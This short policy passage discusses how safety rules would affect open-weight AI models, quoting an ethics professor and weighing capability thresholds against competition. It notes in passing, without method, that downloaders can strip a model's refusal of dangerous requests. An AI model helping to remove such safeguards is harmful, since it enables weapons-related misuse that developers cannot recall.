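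Even a neutral safety test would fall hardest on open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that such modified models probably do more harm than good. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand more before a developer publishes the weights of a model that can design weapons, though this would also remove a cheap competitor from the market. If the model had no dangerous abilities, the same demand would only reduce competition. It would be harder to restrict harmless models this way if the stricter rules applied only above a capability threshold set by people with no stake in the sales of closed models.
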